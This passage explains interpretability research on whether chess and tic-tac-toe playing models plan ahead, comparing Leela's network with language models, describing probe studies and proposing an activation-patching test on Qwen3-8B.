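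Most language models also process text in one direction, so each token's activations can depend only on the text before it. Information about the whole board may be available only at the end of the FEN, where it is mixed with everything else the model needs for its answer. In Leela's network, information flows between squares in both directions.

Leela's network and general language models also differ in their training. Leela's network learns to predict a tree search's choices, which rewards any internal shortcut to the result of that search. General language models learn mainly from text, most of it unrelated to chess. When a language model reasons in writing, it can also keep future moves in the text instead of in its activations. Jenner and colleagues say that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models.

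Some experiments on language models use probes to study the current board rather than future moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trains probes on models that learned from chess games. The probes decode the board after the moves played so far, which tests whether a model keeps track of the pieces.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* studies general language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using tic-tac-toe rather than chess. Training with rewards greatly improved their choice of moves. After training, the activations at a middle layer of the best model separated boards much more clearly by how far the game had progressed. Strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, remained far less prominent. Recognizing such a threat requires looking only a very short way ahead. But the method measures which information dominates the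 activations, so it could miss a weaker signal that still affects the move.

The study also shows why probes are not enough, since they can detect information that does not change the model's behavior. Probes perfectly distinguished boards that cannot arise in a real game from legal ones, yet the model kept playing ordinary moves on the impossible boards.

A closer counterpart to the Leela experiments could use Qwen3-8B, whose activations anyone can inspect. The puzzle-trained version finds the correct first move without written reasoning often enough to supply plenty of solved puzzles. A tester could swap a knight for a bishop of the same color, which keeps the FEN the same length, and patch the activations one token at a time. The swap should change the best first move because of its effect on the third ply in one group of puzzles, and on the fifth or seventh ply in others. Repeating the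 probes on Qwen3-8B before its puzzle training would show how much of any signal came from that training. Only the companies that run GPT-5 and Claude could carry out such a test on those models.
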